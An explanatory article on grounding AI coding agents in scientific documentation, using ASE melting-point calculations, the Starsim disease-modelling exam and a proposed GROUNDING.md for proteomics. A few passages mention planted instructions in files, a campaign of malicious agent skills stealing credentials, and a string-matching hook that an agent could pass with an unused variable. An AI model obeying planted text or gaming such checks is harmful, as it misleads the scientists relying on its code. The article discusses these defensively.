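# Grounding AI coding agents in domain documentation for specialised sciences

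## What coding agents get wrong in specialised sciences, and what grounding adds

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, writes and runs code, and acts on the results over many steps. Scientists use these agents to clean data, run simulations and write new analysis software. The agents do well at general programming, which has an enormous number of public examples, but they are less dependable in specialised science. An agent may call a function that does not exist, break a rule that every specialist knows, or recommend work that no laboratory would carry out. Grounding means tying an agent's output to trusted material outside the model, such as documents, tools or test results.

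### How a coding agent works

The model on its own takes in text and produces text. The program around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions, such as opening files and running commands, and passes the output back to the model. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and OpenAI's Codex are both harnesses. According to Anthropic, a harness also controls permissions and runs the loop that chains actions together.

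Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides that loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. If a user asks the agent to fix failing tests, it might run the tests, read the errors, find, read and edit the relevant source files, and run the tests again. Each result is added to the model's input for the next step, so the agent can correct many of its own mistakes without help.

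All of this passes through the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. The window holds the conversation, the files the agent has opened, command output and any standing instructions. When it fills up, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, which can omit detailed instructions from early in the session. A new session starts without the earlier conversation. An agent's information about a field therefore comes either from the model's training, which ended before the session began, or from text added to the window during the session.

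### Why training leaves gaps

Setiawan, Tambay and colleagues (2026) report in *LLMoxie* on twenty months of work by research software engineers at the University of Washington. They say off-the-shelf agents write Python that runs but ignores the conventions of the communities whose libraries it calls. They attribute this partly to training data and benchmarks that come mainly from commercial software. Scientific code reads specialised file formats, such as FITS and NetCDF, and its users care more about whether others can reproduce and audit the result than about polish.

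Libraries also change after training ends. *DocPrompting* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model cannot have learned a function released after its training, and that even a familiar function can have arguments the model has never seen. Similarly, *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) identifies private codebases and proprietary interfaces as places where models are more likely to make things up.

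Laboratory practice is probably harder to document than any software library, because much of it is tacit knowledge that practitioners gain from experience and seldom write down. A methods section usually describes the procedure that worked and rarely mentions the ones the group dropped because they took too much instrument time.

Newer models can close some gaps without grounding. The Washington group's first pilot let general-purpose models search the literature and unpublished data of a large astronomical survey. Once the survey data became public, newer open-weight models answered questions about the survey so well that searching public material no longer gave an advantage. The search remained useful for data that the group could not send to an outside model.

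### One invented request, four kinds of error

Suppose a materials scientist asks an agent to compute the melting temperature of aluminium by molecular dynamics and to suggest how to confirm the answer. Molecular dynamics simulates the motion of atoms in tiny time steps, using the forces between them. The agent uses the Atomic Simulation Environment (ASE), a Python library for such calculations. The request and the agent's mistakes are invented, but the software and physics are real.

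The agent begins by importing a function, `find_melting_point`, from ASE. There is no such function. This is a hallucination in the narrow sense: output stated as fact that has no basis. It does little damage here, because Python stops with an error and the agent reads the error at its next step. An invented parameter can be worse, since some programs silently ignore a setting they do not recognise. (Gao and colleagues use "hallucination" more widely, for code that is grammatical but wrong in meaning, impossible to run, or at odds with what the user asked.)

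Agents can also reproduce outdated usage. According to ASE's *Molecular dynamics*, some modules in versions before 3.21.0 expected temperature as an energy, $kT$ in electronvolts, while others expected kelvin. Current versions take a parameter `temperature_K`. The old `temperature` parameter remains in ASE's published source code for Langevin dynamics, a way of holding a simulation at a chosen temperature, but the developers mark it as deprecated and give its unit as the electronvolt. An agent whose model learned from both old and new scripts might write `temperature=1000` to mean 1000 K. Python accepts the line because the parameter still exists, but one electronvolt corresponds to about 11,600 K, so the target temperature would be about 11.6 million kelvin.

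With the units repaired, the agent builds a perfect aluminium crystal, heats it until it turns liquid, and reports the temperature at which that happened. This code runs properly and the answer is too high, an example of code that is scientifically invalid. The melting temperature $T_m$ is the point at which solid and liquid have equal molar Gibbs free energies at a given pressure $P$:

$$G_{\text{solid}}(T_m, P) = G_{\text{liquid}}(T_m, P)$$

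A simulated crystal without defects or surfaces has no site where melting can begin, so it stays solid above $T_m$, an effect called superheating. *Melting Behavior and Phase Stability of CaO from Neural Network Potentials* (2026) explains that such a crystal melts only at a significantly higher temperature, where the lattice itself collapses. One standard correction, two-phase coexistence, simulates solid and liquid side by side, so the boundary between them can move either way. *Overestimation of melting temperatures calculated by first-principles molecular dynamics simulations* (2024) cites work by Belonoshko in which coexistence lowered the calculated melting temperature of magnesium oxide by more than 1000 K.

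The same paper notes that the simulated samples are about as small as nanoparticles, and that small size may itself lower the melting temperature. If it does, the corrected value would be too low for the bulk material. Always using coexistence is still a better default than heating a perfect crystal, but an agent that did so would also need to test whether sample size affects the result.

Finally, the agent recommends confirming the answer by repeating the coexistence run with quantum-mechanical forces on a hundred thousand atoms. That might be more accurate in principle, but nobody would use that much computer time, especially for aluminium, whose melting point of 933 K is in standard handbooks. This is an impractical suggestion, meaning advice that may be correct in principle but that the field would not carry out because of cost, time, equipment or known pitfalls.

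The agent catches only some of these mistakes by running its code. The missing function shows up at once, and the absurd temperature soon afterwards, when the crystal flies apart. But nothing in the output shows that the crystal has superheated, and the calculation that needs too much computing power never runs at all.

### Ways to ground an agent

Scientists can make better material available to an agent in several ways, and real projects combine them. For features that Claude Code has, the loading times below come from Anthropic's *Extend Claude Code*; other harnesses may differ.

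| Method | What enters the context window | When | Errors it could prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context file | The whole file | At the start of the session | Any of the four, for the few rules that fit |
| Skill | Name and description, then instructions, then reference files | At the start, when the agent opens the skill, and as needed | Any of the four, if the agent opens it |
| Retrieval | The best-matching passages | At each search | Mainly invented functions and outdated usage |
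| MCP server | Tool names, then full tool descriptions and results | At the start, then on use | Depends on the documents or tools it offers |
| Domain tool | A description of the tool and its result | When the agent calls it | Invented functions, outdated usage and invalid science, within the steps the tool performs |
| Executable check | Nothing, or a report of the failure | After an edit or a run | Invented functions and outdated usage; invalid science if someone has written a test for it |

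A context file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, contains standing instructions. For the aluminium request, it might include "pass temperatures as `temperature_K`" and "never report a melting point from a heated perfect crystal". The whole file takes up room in every request, even those unrelated to melting. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* recommends fewer than 200 lines, because models follow longer files less well, and warns that the model may choose arbitrarily between contradictory rules.

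A skill avoids most of that overhead by loading in stages. It is a folder with instructions for one kind of task, and often scripts and references. Agent Skills' *Specification* puts the name and description at about 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and recommends fewer than 5,000 for the main instructions, which load only when the agent opens the skill. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill as $S = (C, \pi, T, R)$, where $C$ is the condition under which the skill applies, $\pi$ is the policy that determines each action, $T$ is the condition for stopping, and $R$ is the interface through which the agent calls the skill. By this definition, a stored prompt is not a skill because it doesn't specify when to start or stop.

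The contents of a melting-point skill more or less exist already. *An Agentic Orchestration of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) prints two prompts for finding aluminium's melting point with LAMMPS, a molecular dynamics program. One is a single sentence that names the two-phase method. The other spells out a search by bisection. The agent starts with a lower and an upper temperature that should enclose the melting point, picks a trial temperature $T_{\text{trial}}$ between them, and lets solid and liquid evolve together at zero pressure and constant enthalpy, with no thermostat. Below the melting point some of the liquid freezes and releases heat, so the sample warms. Above it some of the solid melts and absorbs heat, so the sample cools. The prompt turns this into a rule:

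$$\bar T_{\text{late}} \ge T_{\text{trial}} \;\Rightarrow\; T_{\text{low}} \leftarrow T_{\text{trial}}, \qquad \text{otherwise } T_{\text{high}} \leftarrow T_{\text{trial}}$$

where $\bar T_{\text{late}}$ is the average temperature towards the end of the run. If each trial sits at the midpoint, six rounds narrow a 400 K bracket to about 6 K. In Jiang and colleagues' terms the bisection is $\pi$, and $T$ is a bracket narrower than the chosen tolerance. The longer prompt also lists common LAMMPS mistakes, such as misuse of thermostats, which is the sort of thing an experienced user knows and a beginner finds out.

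Retrieval means searching a collection and placing the best-matching passages in the context window. It suits manuals too large for any context file, and some agents, such as MatClaw in materials science, also search source code. Retrieval works best when the agent has some idea of what it doesn't know. For example, an agent unsure how to set a temperature will search for "temperature" and may well find `temperature_K`. But it has no reason to look up superheating if it doesn't suspect the problem, and a search for how to heat a crystal could return clear instructions for the wrong procedure.

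An MCP server is a program that offers tools or documents to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a shared interface. One server might search ASE's current manual, and another might run a calculation and return a number. The protocol itself doesn't correct an agent's errors, so the benefit depends on the tools and documents the server offers.

*MyTm* (2026) describes a toolkit that automates melting-temperature calculations. Because specialists have written the procedure into the code, an agent using the toolkit has fewer decisions to get wrong, though some remain. For instance, starting from a crystal with defects reduces superheating, but the result then depends on the size and concentration of the defects, so the user has to run several tests.

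Executable checks come at the end of the work. A script could confirm that both solid and liquid were still present late in the run, or compare the result with 933 K, with some tolerance for the approximate forces. Neither check requires the model to have read about superheating.

The quantum calculation that needs more computing resources than the group has is the hardest of the four mistakes to address. A test cannot easily detect it, and a tool for melting points would not help. Curated documentation, meaning reference material that people who know the field have chosen, written or corrected, could help, but only if one of them recorded the group's computing limits.

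### Why a written rule may not be enough

Adding text to the context window changes the model's input, but the output also depends on everything else in the window and on what the model learned in training. Old scripts in the training data make the model more likely to write `temperature=`, while a line in a context file can make it less likely. The model will usually follow the line, but Anthropic calls a rule of this kind "a request, not a guarantee". Its *Steering Claude Code* (2026) acknowledges that a model can fail to follow a written rule in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or when a file it reads contains planted instructions.

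The agent's context may also lack the text it needs. The agent can miss a skill if its description is vague, and a summary made to save space can drop an instruction that the user typed an hour earlier. Adding more text may not fix this. Setiawan and colleagues found that large, undifferentiated context made results worse, and that selecting the relevant parts improved them substantially.

For a rule that must always hold, Anthropic recommends a hook, which the harness runs whenever a certain event occurs, regardless of what the model chooses. A hook could inspect every file the agent is about to save and reject any that uses the deprecated `temperature` argument, with an error message telling the model why. But this only works if the rule can be written as a program. Checking for a forbidden argument is easy to program, and checking that two phases are present takes some work. I doubt anyone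 could write a program that judges whether an experiment is worth a month of instrument time.

### Where retrieval and skills came from

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) gave retrieval combined with text generation its usual name, RAG. Zhou and colleagues carried the idea over to code and documentation. Given a request $r$, their system scores each document $d$ in a collection $D$ by its similarity to the request, $s(d, r)$, and keeps the best few (ten in the experiments) as a selection $K$. It then generates code from the request and that selection alone:

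$$K = \operatorname{top}_{10}\,\{\, s(d, r) : d \in D \,\}, \qquad \text{code} \sim p(\,\cdot \mid r, K)$$

If the search misses the right page, the model writing the code doesn't receive it. One experiment used 1,879 shell commands, with no command in the test set appearing in training. The language model T5 named the right command in 10% of cases without the manuals and 30% with them. The experiment also tested Codex, then the name of an OpenAI model, with the correct command name supplied in advance. Adding passages from the manual raised the share of its command lines that exactly matched the reference from 22% to 32%, so about two thirds still differed. Exact matching is a harsh measure, and the models were far weaker than those of 2026, so these figures are a poor guide to how often a current agent would fail. They do show that supplying documentation doesn't guarantee correct code.

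Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* introduced the skill format in October 2025, and the company made it an open standard that December. With skills, the model reads a list of descriptions and decides which folder to open, whereas a retrieval system typically ranks passages by similarity to a query. The announcement advises skill authors to run an agent on representative tasks first, then write the skill to address the failures they see. Jiang and colleagues cite the SkillsBench benchmark as evidence that curated skills help more than those that models write for themselves. They also describe a campaign that placed nearly 1,200 malicious skills in an agent marketplace to steal passwords and keys, which shows that a skill's reliability depends on its source.

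### Claude Science and LLMoxie

Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) announced an application that gives a coordinating agent more than 60 curated skills and connectors for fields such as genomics, structural biology and cheminformatics. Anthropic's *Connectors and skills* explains that connectors reach external data sources, while skills are written instructions on how to run a method, which tools to use and what to verify. Separate skills cover AlphaFold2, Boltz-2 and other protein structure models. A reviewer agent checks for wrong citations, untraceable numbers, and figures that do not match their code. Scientists can also save their own pipelines as skills. But skills imported from GitHub do not update automatically, so an old copy could still contain a parameter that a library has since dropped.

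For *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, Mackenzie spoke to three scientists who had used the application, at least two of them with early access from Anthropic. Stephen Francis, who studies brain tumours at the University of California, San Francisco, said that it often lists the three next analyses he has in mind and adds a couple more, though not all of its ideas are fruitful. Jérôme Lecoq of the Allen Institute uses it for literature reviews. He valued the record of where each fact came from, but found that the application made occasional mistakes, could not access papers behind paywalls, and was poor at judging which studies to trust. Such judgement relies on tacit knowledge, which a skill cannot supply until somebody writes down how they judge a study. Kelvin Lau, a researcher in Lausanne, found the application more transparent than regular Claude because it shows each step and the reason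 for it. Mackenzie reports no systematic comparison with and without the skills, so these remarks cannot show how much the grounding contributed.

The Washington engineers built something similar for people who write research software. Their underlying platform, LLMoxie, manages model access and budgets and masks personal data. The RSE-Plugins sit on top of it and are packages of agents and skills for Claude Code. One skill covers the astronomy library Astropy, including coordinate systems, physical units and time scales. Another covers Xarray, which handles labelled arrays of climate and satellite data. Another plugin guides the agent through research, planning, implementation and validation, and keeps a written record as it goes.

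Setiawan and colleagues saw clear gains on new projects but more mixed results in complex debugging, old code and work that needed fine-grained correctness. Students without strong knowledge of the domain sometimes built errors into their code without noticing. These observations come from the plugins' developers, who ran no controlled study and report no measurements of code quality.

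## Starsim: skills and documentation servers for a disease-modelling library

The developers of Starsim, a Python library that simulates how diseases spread, wrote an exam to test their plugins and compared scores with and without the added material, whereas the Washington engineers judged theirs by experience. Starsim's developers work at the Institute for Disease Modeling (IDM), a research group within the Gates Foundation. IDM's *Starsim* lists HPV vaccination, HIV services, tuberculosis and family planning among the areas where the library's models have informed real decisions, so a coding error could affect health policy.

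### How Starsim works

Starsim is an agent-based model, in which an "agent" is a simulated person, not a coding agent. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) describes the population as a matrix, with one row per person and columns for age, sex, infection status and other properties. The values change at each time step as people meet, infect each other, recover or die. Users assemble a simulation from modules for diseases, contact networks, births and deaths, and interventions such as vaccines. The first tutorial, IDM's *T1*, simulates an epidemic among 10,000 people in about twenty lines of code. Research models are much longer because researchers write their own modules.

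The library handles random numbers in an unusual way. Many simulations draw them all from one central sequence. SciPy's *Starsim* (2024), a conference abstract, explains that Starsim has a separate generator for each time step and type of event, and draws a separate number for each person. The method is called common random numbers. Suppose an analyst runs the same epidemic without a vaccine and with one, and compares the numbers of deaths, $Y_0$ and $Y_1$. The variance of the difference is

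$$\operatorname{Var}(Y_0 - Y_1) = \operatorname{Var}(Y_0) + \operatorname{Var}(Y_1) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(Y_0, Y_1)$$

If the two runs use unrelated random numbers, the covariance is zero. With common random numbers, a person the vaccine doesn't affect gets the same random draws in both runs, so the two counts tend to rise and fall together, and the last term removes much of the noise.

A coding agent could easily break this by using `np.random.rand()`, the usual way to get a random number in scientific Python, which draws from a single shared sequence. If a custom vaccine module does that, one extra draw in one scenario shifts every later draw from the sequence. The comparison between scenarios is then noisier than it should be. As with the superheated crystal, nothing in the output shows the mistake, because the code runs and each scenario looks plausible.

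### Why general-purpose models fall short

SciPy's *Vibes, meet rigor* (2026), the abstract of the team's talk about the exam, names two obstacles for AI tools: limited context windows and out-of-date information. The second is easy to see in the release history. IDM's *What's new* (2024) lists 19 releases between May and November 2024. Version 2.0 came out less than three months after version 1.0, and in general scripts for the old version do not work with the new one. For example, an intervention used to do its work in a method called `apply` and now does it in `step`:

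```python
# Starsim 1.0
def apply(self, sim):
    ...

# Starsim 2.0
def step(self):
    sim = self.sim
    ...
```

A model may mix the two, as with ASE's old and new temperature parameters. Version 2.0 also attached units of time to durations and rates. The default unit is the year, so an agent that writes `ss.dur(10)` for a ten-day infection could produce one that lasts ten years.

Popular libraries change quickly too, but models have seen far more text about them. Rosenfeld, Kerr and Lundin (2025), in *What a diff makes*, report that GPT-4o mini could explain LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building applications on language models, in detail. It could not describe Starsim accurately. (All three work at IDM, and Kerr also gave the SciPy talk.)

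Some local conventions conflict with general programming habits. IDM has a Claude Code plugin that audits documentation, and its sample configuration includes instructions never to recommend type hints and not to object to `import *` from Starsim. Most Python style guides advise against `import *`, so an agent without that instruction would probably change it.

### How the team built Starsim-AI

Starsim-AI started as a small toolset, and an earlier package page for Starsim mentions only an MCP server. The toolset the team tested included skills as well as servers for both Starsim and Sciris, a scientific Python library that Starsim uses throughout. The package page for Starsim 3.7.4, released in November 2026, also lists agents, plugins, and skills for general software engineering and debugging.

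Claude Code drafted the Starsim skills from the tutorials and user guide, and core developers then reviewed and revised them for accuracy and completeness. The skills are Markdown files that cover particular features and problems, including statistical distributions, constructing a simulation, and calibration (adjusting a model's parameters until its output matches real data).

This division of labour saves the experts most of the typing. Their review is probably still worthwhile, because SkillsBench found that curated skills help more than skills models write for themselves. But a reviewer is more likely to notice a wrong statement than a missing one. If the tutorials contain no warning against `np.random.rand()`, the draft won't either, and a developer has to think of adding one.

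The skill file for sim-tools, a different Python simulation package, illustrates the format. Its header gives a name, a licence, the required Python version and a condition for use: "Use when writing Python code that uses the sim_tools package." The file then gives installation instructions and an overview of the package's classes. A list of classes can stop an agent from inventing one, but it gives little help with building a valid simulation. A skill organised around a problem can help more. For example, a hypothetical Starsim skill on interventions might state that custom code belongs in `step`, that every random choice must go through a Starsim distribution, and that every duration needs an explicit unit.

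### The Starsim exam

The team wrote the exam questions from Starsim's online documentation and followed the structure of SciCode, a benchmark of 65 scientific research problems. The UK AI Security Institute's *SciCode* describes main problems split into subproblems that the model solves in order, where later code may depend on earlier answers. A Starsim question in this style could ask the model to create a population, then add a disease, then add a vaccine campaign. Answers pass or fail based on unit tests, short programs that run the submitted code and check what it does. The team ran the exam with Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* describes as an open-source framework for evaluating language models.

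Two Anthropic models took the exam with and without Starsim-AI. Two OpenAI models took it only without.

| Model | Without Starsim-AI | With Starsim-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, two-minute limit | 13% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Between 17% and 70% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2 | Between 17% and 70% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 mini | 17% | Not tested |

Two rows give a range because the team published only the highest and lowest of the scores obtained without tools. For Opus, the failure rate fell from $100 - 70 = 30\%$ to $100 - 91 = 9\%$, a reduction by a factor of $30/9 \approx 3.3$, which the team rounds to three.

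The tools made a bigger difference under a two-minute limit, where Opus with them did nearly as well as Opus alone with no time limit. Without a limit, adding skills shortened the work by up to 20%. A 20% saving would bring a task under two minutes only if it had taken less than two and a half minutes before. Unless about half the exam questions originally took between two and two and a half minutes, the tools must have saved much more than 20% on some of them. Opus alone may have spent its first two minutes finding out how the library works.

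Longer reasoning doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Scores correlated strongly with token use across models ($R^2 = 0.61$), but the skills increased token use by only 1–3%.

### Tools or a better model?

According to the 2026 SciPy abstract, access to tools improved performance more than choosing the best model did. The scores support this for a scientist who uses Sonnet. Sonnet scored 78 with the tools, while Opus scored 70 without them, so adding the tools gains 8 points more than switching to Opus, whatever Sonnet scored without tools.

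For a scientist who uses GPT-5 mini, the known results count against the claim. Switching to Opus adds 53 points, while the tools added 21 to Opus. Starsim-AI would have to lift GPT-5 mini above 70% to help more than the switch, and the team didn't test the two together. The results therefore support the claim for two strong models from one company, but not yet for weak models or other companies' models.

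Even the 8-point lead, 78% against 70%, may be due to chance. The team has not published the number of questions. With 100 independent questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 points, so a repeat of the exam could plausibly reverse the order. The rise from 70% to 91% would be much less likely to be due to chance, at nearly four standard errors, but with only 20 questions it would be less than two standard errors.

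It is also unclear from the abstract whether the models without tools worked "in agent mode", as the models with tools did. If they had only one attempt at each answer, some of the 21 points came from the harness rather than the Starsim material. The team also did not report separate scores for the skills and the servers, so a group with time to build only one of them can't tell from these results which to choose.

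The exam questions also came from the same online documentation as the skills, which Claude Code drafted from the tutorials and user guide. The exam is a fair test of whether an agent can find and apply what the documentation contains, which is a large part of everyday work with a library. It is weaker evidence about research code, where the difficulty is often something the documentation leaves out.

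A stricter test would take its questions from other sources, such as bugs that developers had fixed in published disease models. It would also compare agents given the raw documentation with agents given the corrected skills, to show whether the experts' work added anything beyond access to the text.

I still take the main result seriously because a 21-point gain is large for almost no extra tokens, and the exam measured work that Starsim users do. But newer models may need less help, as happened with the public survey data in Washington.

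### Keeping the skills current

Core developers corrected the first set of skills, and the same people will presumably have to update them. That could be a lot of work, judging by the release history. The developers reworked Starsim's calibration class in version 2.0 and completely rewrote it seven weeks later in version 2.2, so a calibration skill written between those releases would have been out of date within weeks.

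The chat assistant for another IDM package has fallen behind the package itself. IDM's *laser-measles* introduces a measles modelling package and recommends the assistant, JENNER-MEASLES, as the fastest way to get started. The assistant is fixed at version 0.9.4 of the package, although the same page recommends 0.10 to new users and warns that details may differ. IDM's *What's new* (2026) shows that the package had reached 0.13.0 by May 2026. IDM also offers Claude Code users an MCP server that connects the agent to the documentation and source code.

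Reading from a live source in this way avoids one kind of staleness. Miro's *Skills Development*, guidance from the maker of an online whiteboard, forbids skill authors to copy parameter definitions or even mention parameter names, so the agent has to fetch them from the server each time. Miro warns that copies gradually drift until they contradict the real tools and lead the agent to avoid features that work. A Starsim skill written under this rule would explain why durations need units and leave the exact syntax to the server. The extra lookup takes time, though, and the server will still return outdated information if its documentation is out of date.

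Miro's rule comes from practice, and no measurements support it. The Starsim team's evidence on version changes is indirect. Rosenfeld and colleagues used language models to update TyphoidSim, a typhoid model, from Starsim 1.0.3 to 2.2.0. Those versions are less than two months apart, yet the update required 220 changes. The language models were given the old TyphoidSim code and a diff listing every line that had changed in the relevant library files. One run found the right place for 144 of the changes (65%) and made 104 of them (47%) exactly as in the finished version. Four runs combined got 131 exactly right. These figures may be somewhat generous, because a developer produced the finished version by merging four runs of the same tool and correcting the result by hand.

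In a separate comparison, the team gave models a library's name and version numbers alone, its new code, or the diff. The code and the diff generally helped with Starsim and with Parcels, an ocean-particle simulator. With LangChain, the models passed more tests when they had neither. All the models dated from 2024. Even the best combination passed only 2.2 tests on average, partly because one syntax error makes every test in a project fail.

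These experiments show that models have trouble updating old code even when they are given the changes. They don't measure how much an outdated skill misleads an agent that could otherwise have found the right answer. The Starsim exam could measure that directly by running the same model twice on the current library, once with current skills and once with last year's.

The damage also depends on how the library handles outdated usage. Since version 0.12.0, laser-measles has rejected any component parameter it doesn't recognise, so an agent that follows old instructions at least gets an error message.

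Rerunning the exam after each release would help the Starsim developers find outdated skills, but only if they also update the questions and the installed library. If the skills, questions and library all stay at the old version, the score will stay high while users of the new release get broken code.

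## GROUNDING.md: a rule document for proteomics software

Starsim's skills cover one library, and its developers can correct them. Proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, does not rely on a single library. Researchers choose among MaxQuant, FragPipe, OpenMS, Skyline and other packages, and some now ask a coding agent to write new software. That agent needs the rules that any valid proteomics program must follow.

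*Agentic AI-Assisted Coding Offers a Unique Opportunity to Instill Epistemic Grounding* (Palmblad, Ragland and Neely, 2026) proposes putting those rules in a file called GROUNDING.md. A scientific community would own the file, and the rules in it would take precedence over the user's plan, the project's context file and any skill. Palmblad works at Leiden University Medical Center, and Ragland and Neely work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They posted the proposal in April 2026 and published a more cautious version in the *Journal of Proteome Research* in July.

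### Hard Constraints and Convention Parameters

The file contains two kinds of rule. A Hard Constraint is a condition that results must meet to be scientifically valid, and the agent should refuse any request that breaks one. A Convention Parameter is a default the community has agreed on. The agent may depart from it, but should warn the user. Palmblad and colleagues give five examples from their draft for proteomics:

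| Draft rule | What it covers | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| HC-FDR-01 | Control of false identifications | Refuse invalid methods, explain the problem and propose a valid alternative |
| HC-DECOY-01 | Valid decoys, where the error estimate relies on them | Refuse and identify the rule |
| HC-QC-01 | Core quality-control checks | Refuse to remove them without a valid replacement |
| CP-QUANT-01 | MaxLFQ as the default way to combine peptide measurements into protein quantities | Allow other methods, with a warning and a record of the choice |
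| CP-SEARCH-01 | Size of the search and choice of modifications | Warn, recommend a narrower search and record the reason for a wider one |

The wording depends on the kind of rule. Identifications "must use valid false discovery control rather than ad hoc significance thresholds" under HC-FDR-01, while the user's choices "should remain within community-sensible bounds unless justified" under CP-SEARCH-01.

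The draft also covers efficiency, file exchange and testing, but not data security or project management. It contains no step-by-step methods, which the authors would leave to skills.

### Estimating the false discovery rate

To identify proteins, a laboratory usually cuts them into shorter chains called peptides and measures these in a mass spectrometer. Each spectrum is a pattern of fragment masses. A search program compares the spectrum with the peptides in a database and keeps the best match. The program nearly always finds a best match, even when the right peptide is missing from the database, so many matches are wrong.

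The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of accepted matches that are wrong. According to *Target-decoy false discovery rate estimation using Crema* (2024), the most common way to estimate it is target-decoy competition. The program searches the real peptides, called targets, together with decoys, which are shuffled or reversed sequences that should not occur in the sample. If the decoys are realistic and as numerous as the targets, a wrong match is about equally likely to land on either. The number of decoys above a given score is therefore an estimate of the number of wrong targets above it. With 100 decoy matches and 10,000 target matches,

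$$\widehat{\mathrm{FDR}} = \frac{\text{decoy matches}}{\text{target matches}} = \frac{100}{10{,}000} = 1\%$$

So about 100 of the 10,000 target matches are probably wrong, although the method doesn't identify which ones. A stricter score threshold would normally lower the rate, but it would also exclude some correct matches.

Suppose an agent saves time by making decoys for only half the database. An incorrect match is then twice as likely to land on a target as on a decoy, so 100 decoy matches imply about 200 incorrect target matches. The true rate is about 2%, but the program still prints 1%.

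An ad hoc threshold can do far more damage. Suppose the agent accepts every match with a p-value below 0.05, and 60,000 spectra have no correct peptide in the database. About 3,000 of those will pass by chance. If 10,000 correct matches also pass, the false discovery rate is $3{,}000/13{,}000$, or about 23%, rather than the 5% a user might infer from the threshold.

The agent gets no error message in either case. HC-DECOY-01 could prevent the first mistake, but only if the agent detects that its decoys are invalid. R-universe's *Verifiable FDR Diagnostics for Proteomics* (2026) describes a package with "equal-chance checks" for target-decoy searches. A statistical check of that kind might expose the missing decoys even if the agent doesn't detect the problem.

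### How modifications enlarge a search

Peptides can carry chemical modifications, such as an extra oxygen atom on the amino acid methionine. When researchers don't know whether a modification is present, they ask the program to try the peptide both with and without it. This is called a variable modification. If a peptide has $n$ sites and each can carry any one of $k$ modifications or none, the number of possible forms is

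$$(k+1)^n$$

Five sites with one optional modification each give $2^5 = 32$ forms. With five options each, the same sites give $6^5 = 7{,}776$.

Palmblad and colleagues warn that an agent without grounding might search more than 50 variable modifications at once. The number of forms would grow a little more slowly than the formula suggests, because most modifications attach only to certain amino acids. Programs can also limit how many sites are modified at the same time. With a limit of two, the 7,776 forms shrink to $1 + 25 + 250 = 276$.

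A bigger search takes longer and can also find fewer peptides. Each extra candidate is another chance for a wrong peptide to score well, so the program may need a stricter threshold to keep the false discovery rate at 1%. A stricter threshold also rejects correct matches with modest scores.

A warning makes more sense here than a refusal because some studies search widely on purpose to look for unexpected modifications. The rule also addresses impractical suggestions, the hardest kind of error to catch in the aluminium example. An agent that has read the rule can object to a search before anyone uses a week of computing time on it.

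### Which instruction file takes precedence

Palmblad and colleagues rank four kinds of file by how widely they apply and how rarely they should change. `plan.md` is at the bottom and describes the task for one session. `AGENTS.md` comes next, with the rules for one project, followed by `SKILL.md`, which explains one technique. `GROUNDING.md` is at the top because it applies to the whole field. For example, a skill may explain how to build one kind of false discovery filter, while `GROUNDING.md` gives the conditions that every such filter must satisfy.

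Agentomics' *AGENTS.md* shows what the lower levels contain in a real project. It covers a collection of small proteomics and metabolomics tools for which AI agents write all the code, and it requires each tool to have its own directory and list of software requirements. An agent could follow both instructions and still calculate the false discovery rate wrongly.

The ranking is only a proposal, and current harnesses don't enforce it. *Epistemic Grounding for Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex did not load GROUNDING.md automatically in April 2026. The software vendor Unblocked, citing Anthropic's documentation, points out that Claude Code joins its CLAUDE.md files and does not let one override another.

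Palmblad and colleagues therefore want the rules in the system prompt, which the harness supplies before the user's messages and which developers generally train models to give more weight. They advise against putting GROUNDING.md in a skill folder because that would give it the same rank as the techniques it is supposed to constrain. They also hope that future models will learn the rules' priority in training, or that harnesses will build it in. They list language models among the paper's intended readers.

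As a workaround for Codex, Vaughan suggests adding an instruction to AGENTS.md to read GROUNDING.md and treat its rules as overriding everything else. This assumes that AGENTS.md is part of the system context. But *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Vaughan, July 2026) describes Codex as passing AGENTS.md to the model as a user message. If so, the instruction to obey GROUNDING.md has the same formal rank as the request it is meant to overrule.

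Vaughan also recommends a hook as a backstop, and offers a sample script. The script reads the Hard Constraints from the file but doesn't check the code against them. Its two checks are hard-coded Python searches for particular strings. One blocks an edit that contains `open_search` but not `fdr_threshold`, so an agent could pass by defining an unused variable called `fdr_threshold`. A serious version would need a specialist to write a test for each rule and update the tests whenever the community changed the file.

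### The preliminary test

Palmblad and colleagues tested their draft in Claude Code, using Nvidia's open-weight model Nemotron 3 Super instead of an Anthropic model. They chose Nemotron because they had access to it, and acknowledge that it is not a frontier model. They wrote six prompts, each asking for something that would break a different Hard Constraint, and ran every test in a fresh session. Some tests added a conflicting CLAUDE.md with instructions to ignore scientific validity and do what the user wanted.

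To succeed, the agent had to refuse to write the invalid code and explain what was scientifically wrong with it. The April version also required it to cite the relevant rule, while the July version asks for a citation "where possible". An agent that ignored the request and wrote valid code failed, because the authors were testing whether GROUNDING.md could make it refuse. They think instructions for writing valid code belong in a skill.

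The article describes the results in words and gives no success rates. The authors conclude that the file can "substantially increase compliance under the tested conditions", but two things made a large difference:

- **Loading.** Placing the rules in the system prompt worked more consistently than marking them off with XML tags, which are labels at the start and end of a passage. The authors saw similar behaviour in chat systems that let them set the system prompt. They add that the order of the files matters, because models can favour text at the beginning or end of the context and lose track of the rest.
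- **Wording.** The agent complied less when the rules used weaker language, or when other instructions explicitly told it to override them. The April version attributes the file's authority largely to its explicit wording, and warns that similar wording elsewhere in the context may cause conflicts.

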